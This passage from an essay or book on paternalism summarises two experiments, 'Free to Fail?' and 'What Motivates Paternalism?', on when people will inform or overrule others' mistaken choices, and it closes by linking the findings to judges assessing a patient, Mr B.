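In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) studied what ordinary Americans do when they can prevent someone else's mistake. In August 2019, they recruited 8,004 people to match the general population. Each of these "spectators" made one decision about a bonus for a worker from an online labor market. The worker could take $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing. The spectators knew that he was wrong about the odds and was going to choose the gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds.

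Half of the spectators could either take away the worker's choice and give him the $4, or do nothing. The other half could either tell him the correct odds and let him choose, or do nothing. Either intervention would leave him with the $4 he really preferred. The researchers also varied the reason for his mistake. They carried out one in five of the spectators' decisions.

| What the spectator could do | Share who did it when the worker had miscalculated the odds | Share who did it when someone had given him wrong information |
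|---|---|---|
| Give him the $4 without a choice | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Tell him the correct odds | 85.9% | 87.5% |

Most spectators were willing to inform the worker, but not to overrule him. Whether the mistake was his own fault made little difference to their decisions. Republicans and other spectators made very similar decisions, so political disputes about paternalism may be more about whether policies work than about whether interfering is acceptable.

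A spectator might refuse to impose the $4 because she respects the worker's freedom to choose, or because she thinks the gamble is better for him, since it pays $5 on average. To separate these reasons, Bartling and colleagues ran a second experiment, which brought the total to more than 14,000 spectators. A new group had to choose between the $4 and the gamble for the worker and could not leave the choice to him. About 70% of this group chose the $4, but only about a third of the spectators who could leave the choice to him were willing to impose it.

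From these figures, they estimate that 34.4% of spectators are libertarian paternalists, who want the worker to get what he prefers but won't take away his choice. Another 35.4% care only about his welfare, judge it by his own preferences, and would either inform or overrule him. A further 17.5% care only about his welfare but think he is better off with the gamble, so they would do neither. The remaining 13% or so would apparently tell him the odds even though they would have picked the gamble for him.

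These results suggest that many people distinguish the weight of a preference from the authority to act on it. The libertarian paternalists don't seem to think the worker's preference for $4 counts for less because he is confused. They would follow it if they had to choose for him, but they leave the choice to him when he has one.

But it doesn't follow that they are right to leave him to his mistake. A spectator who couldn't tell the worker the odds was in much the same position as someone at Mill's unsafe bridge with no time to shout a warning, and Mill would have grabbed the man. Perhaps the spectators would too, since falling into a river is more dangerous than losing a few dollars on a bad bet. Conly could also accept all the study's results and conclude that most Americans are too reluctant to help. The experiment measures how many people put freedom before welfare, but we would need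 an argument to show that they should.

### Taking away impatient options

Bartling and colleagues told their spectators what the worker would want if he understood the odds. People usually have to guess. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, looked at what they do then, in a laboratory experiment with 303 participants in Cologne in the summer of 2018. These "Choice Architects" decided which options to offer another participant, the "Chooser". For example, the Chooser might be able to get:

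- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

A Choice Architect could remove up to two of the Chooser's three options. She could also write him a message or mark an option as one she advised against, so she didn't have to remove an option just to express an opinion. Removing an option couldn't spare him temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available and then received the available option he had ranked highest. Her pay did not depend on what she removed.

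On this menu, 31% of the Choice Architects removed the €4 option, 15% removed the €2 option and 5% removed the most patient one. Across the four main menus, about 45% removed options in a way that consistently set a minimum level of patience, and 38% never removed anything. They removed an option more often the more money it would cost the Chooser in total.

Most of the Choice Architects meant well. They generally believed that their restrictions would help, and 86% raised another Chooser's pay when they could do so at no cost to themselves. But it is less clear that they were correcting mistakes. Economists often defend such restrictions by pointing out that people give too much weight to whatever they can have immediately. If the Choice Architects had been worried about this, they should have intervened less when even the earlier payment was a week away. Instead, they required slightly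 more patience. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, which makes them more like strong paternalists than weak ones.

They took some account of how Choosers felt about their own impatience. They imposed much more patience on Choosers who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient, so in effect they treated people like Jack and people like Dora differently. But they still didn't let the contented Choosers be as impatient as they liked.

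Ambuehl and colleagues also asked where the Choice Architects got their ideas about what was good for other people. The more patient a Choice Architect was, the more patience she imposed. Opinions on real policies followed the same pattern. For example, lighter drinkers were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes somewhere else. If the Choice Architects had been protecting others from weaknesses they saw in themselves, as Jack might if he voted to ban cigarettes, those who made impatient choices for themselves should have been the strictest.

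The Choice Architects also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. A patient Choice Architect set a stricter limit than an impatient one but didn't expect it to affect more people, because she thought most Choosers were patient too. So a Choice Architect who wanted to stop only a few unusually impatient people could end up overruling many ordinary ones.

The experiment measured what the Choice Architects thought of the Choosers' decisions, not whether the restrictions were good for the Choosers. Someone who takes €4 today instead of €13 in six months may regret it, or he may need the money now for bus fare. The Choice Architects could have been right about his choice for poor reasons. Still, the results give us grounds to distrust people's confidence that someone else is choosing badly, especially when they know little about him and would have chosen differently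 themselves.

Judges may be prone to the same error when they ask whether a wish is rational and sensible. They usually know much more about the person than the Choice Architects did, but someone has to gather that information. Jackson had two recent reports of conversations with Mr B that he thought were excellent, but he still spent more than an hour at Mr B's bedside before deciding. He said the meeting gave him a deeper understanding of Mr B's personality and view of the world.
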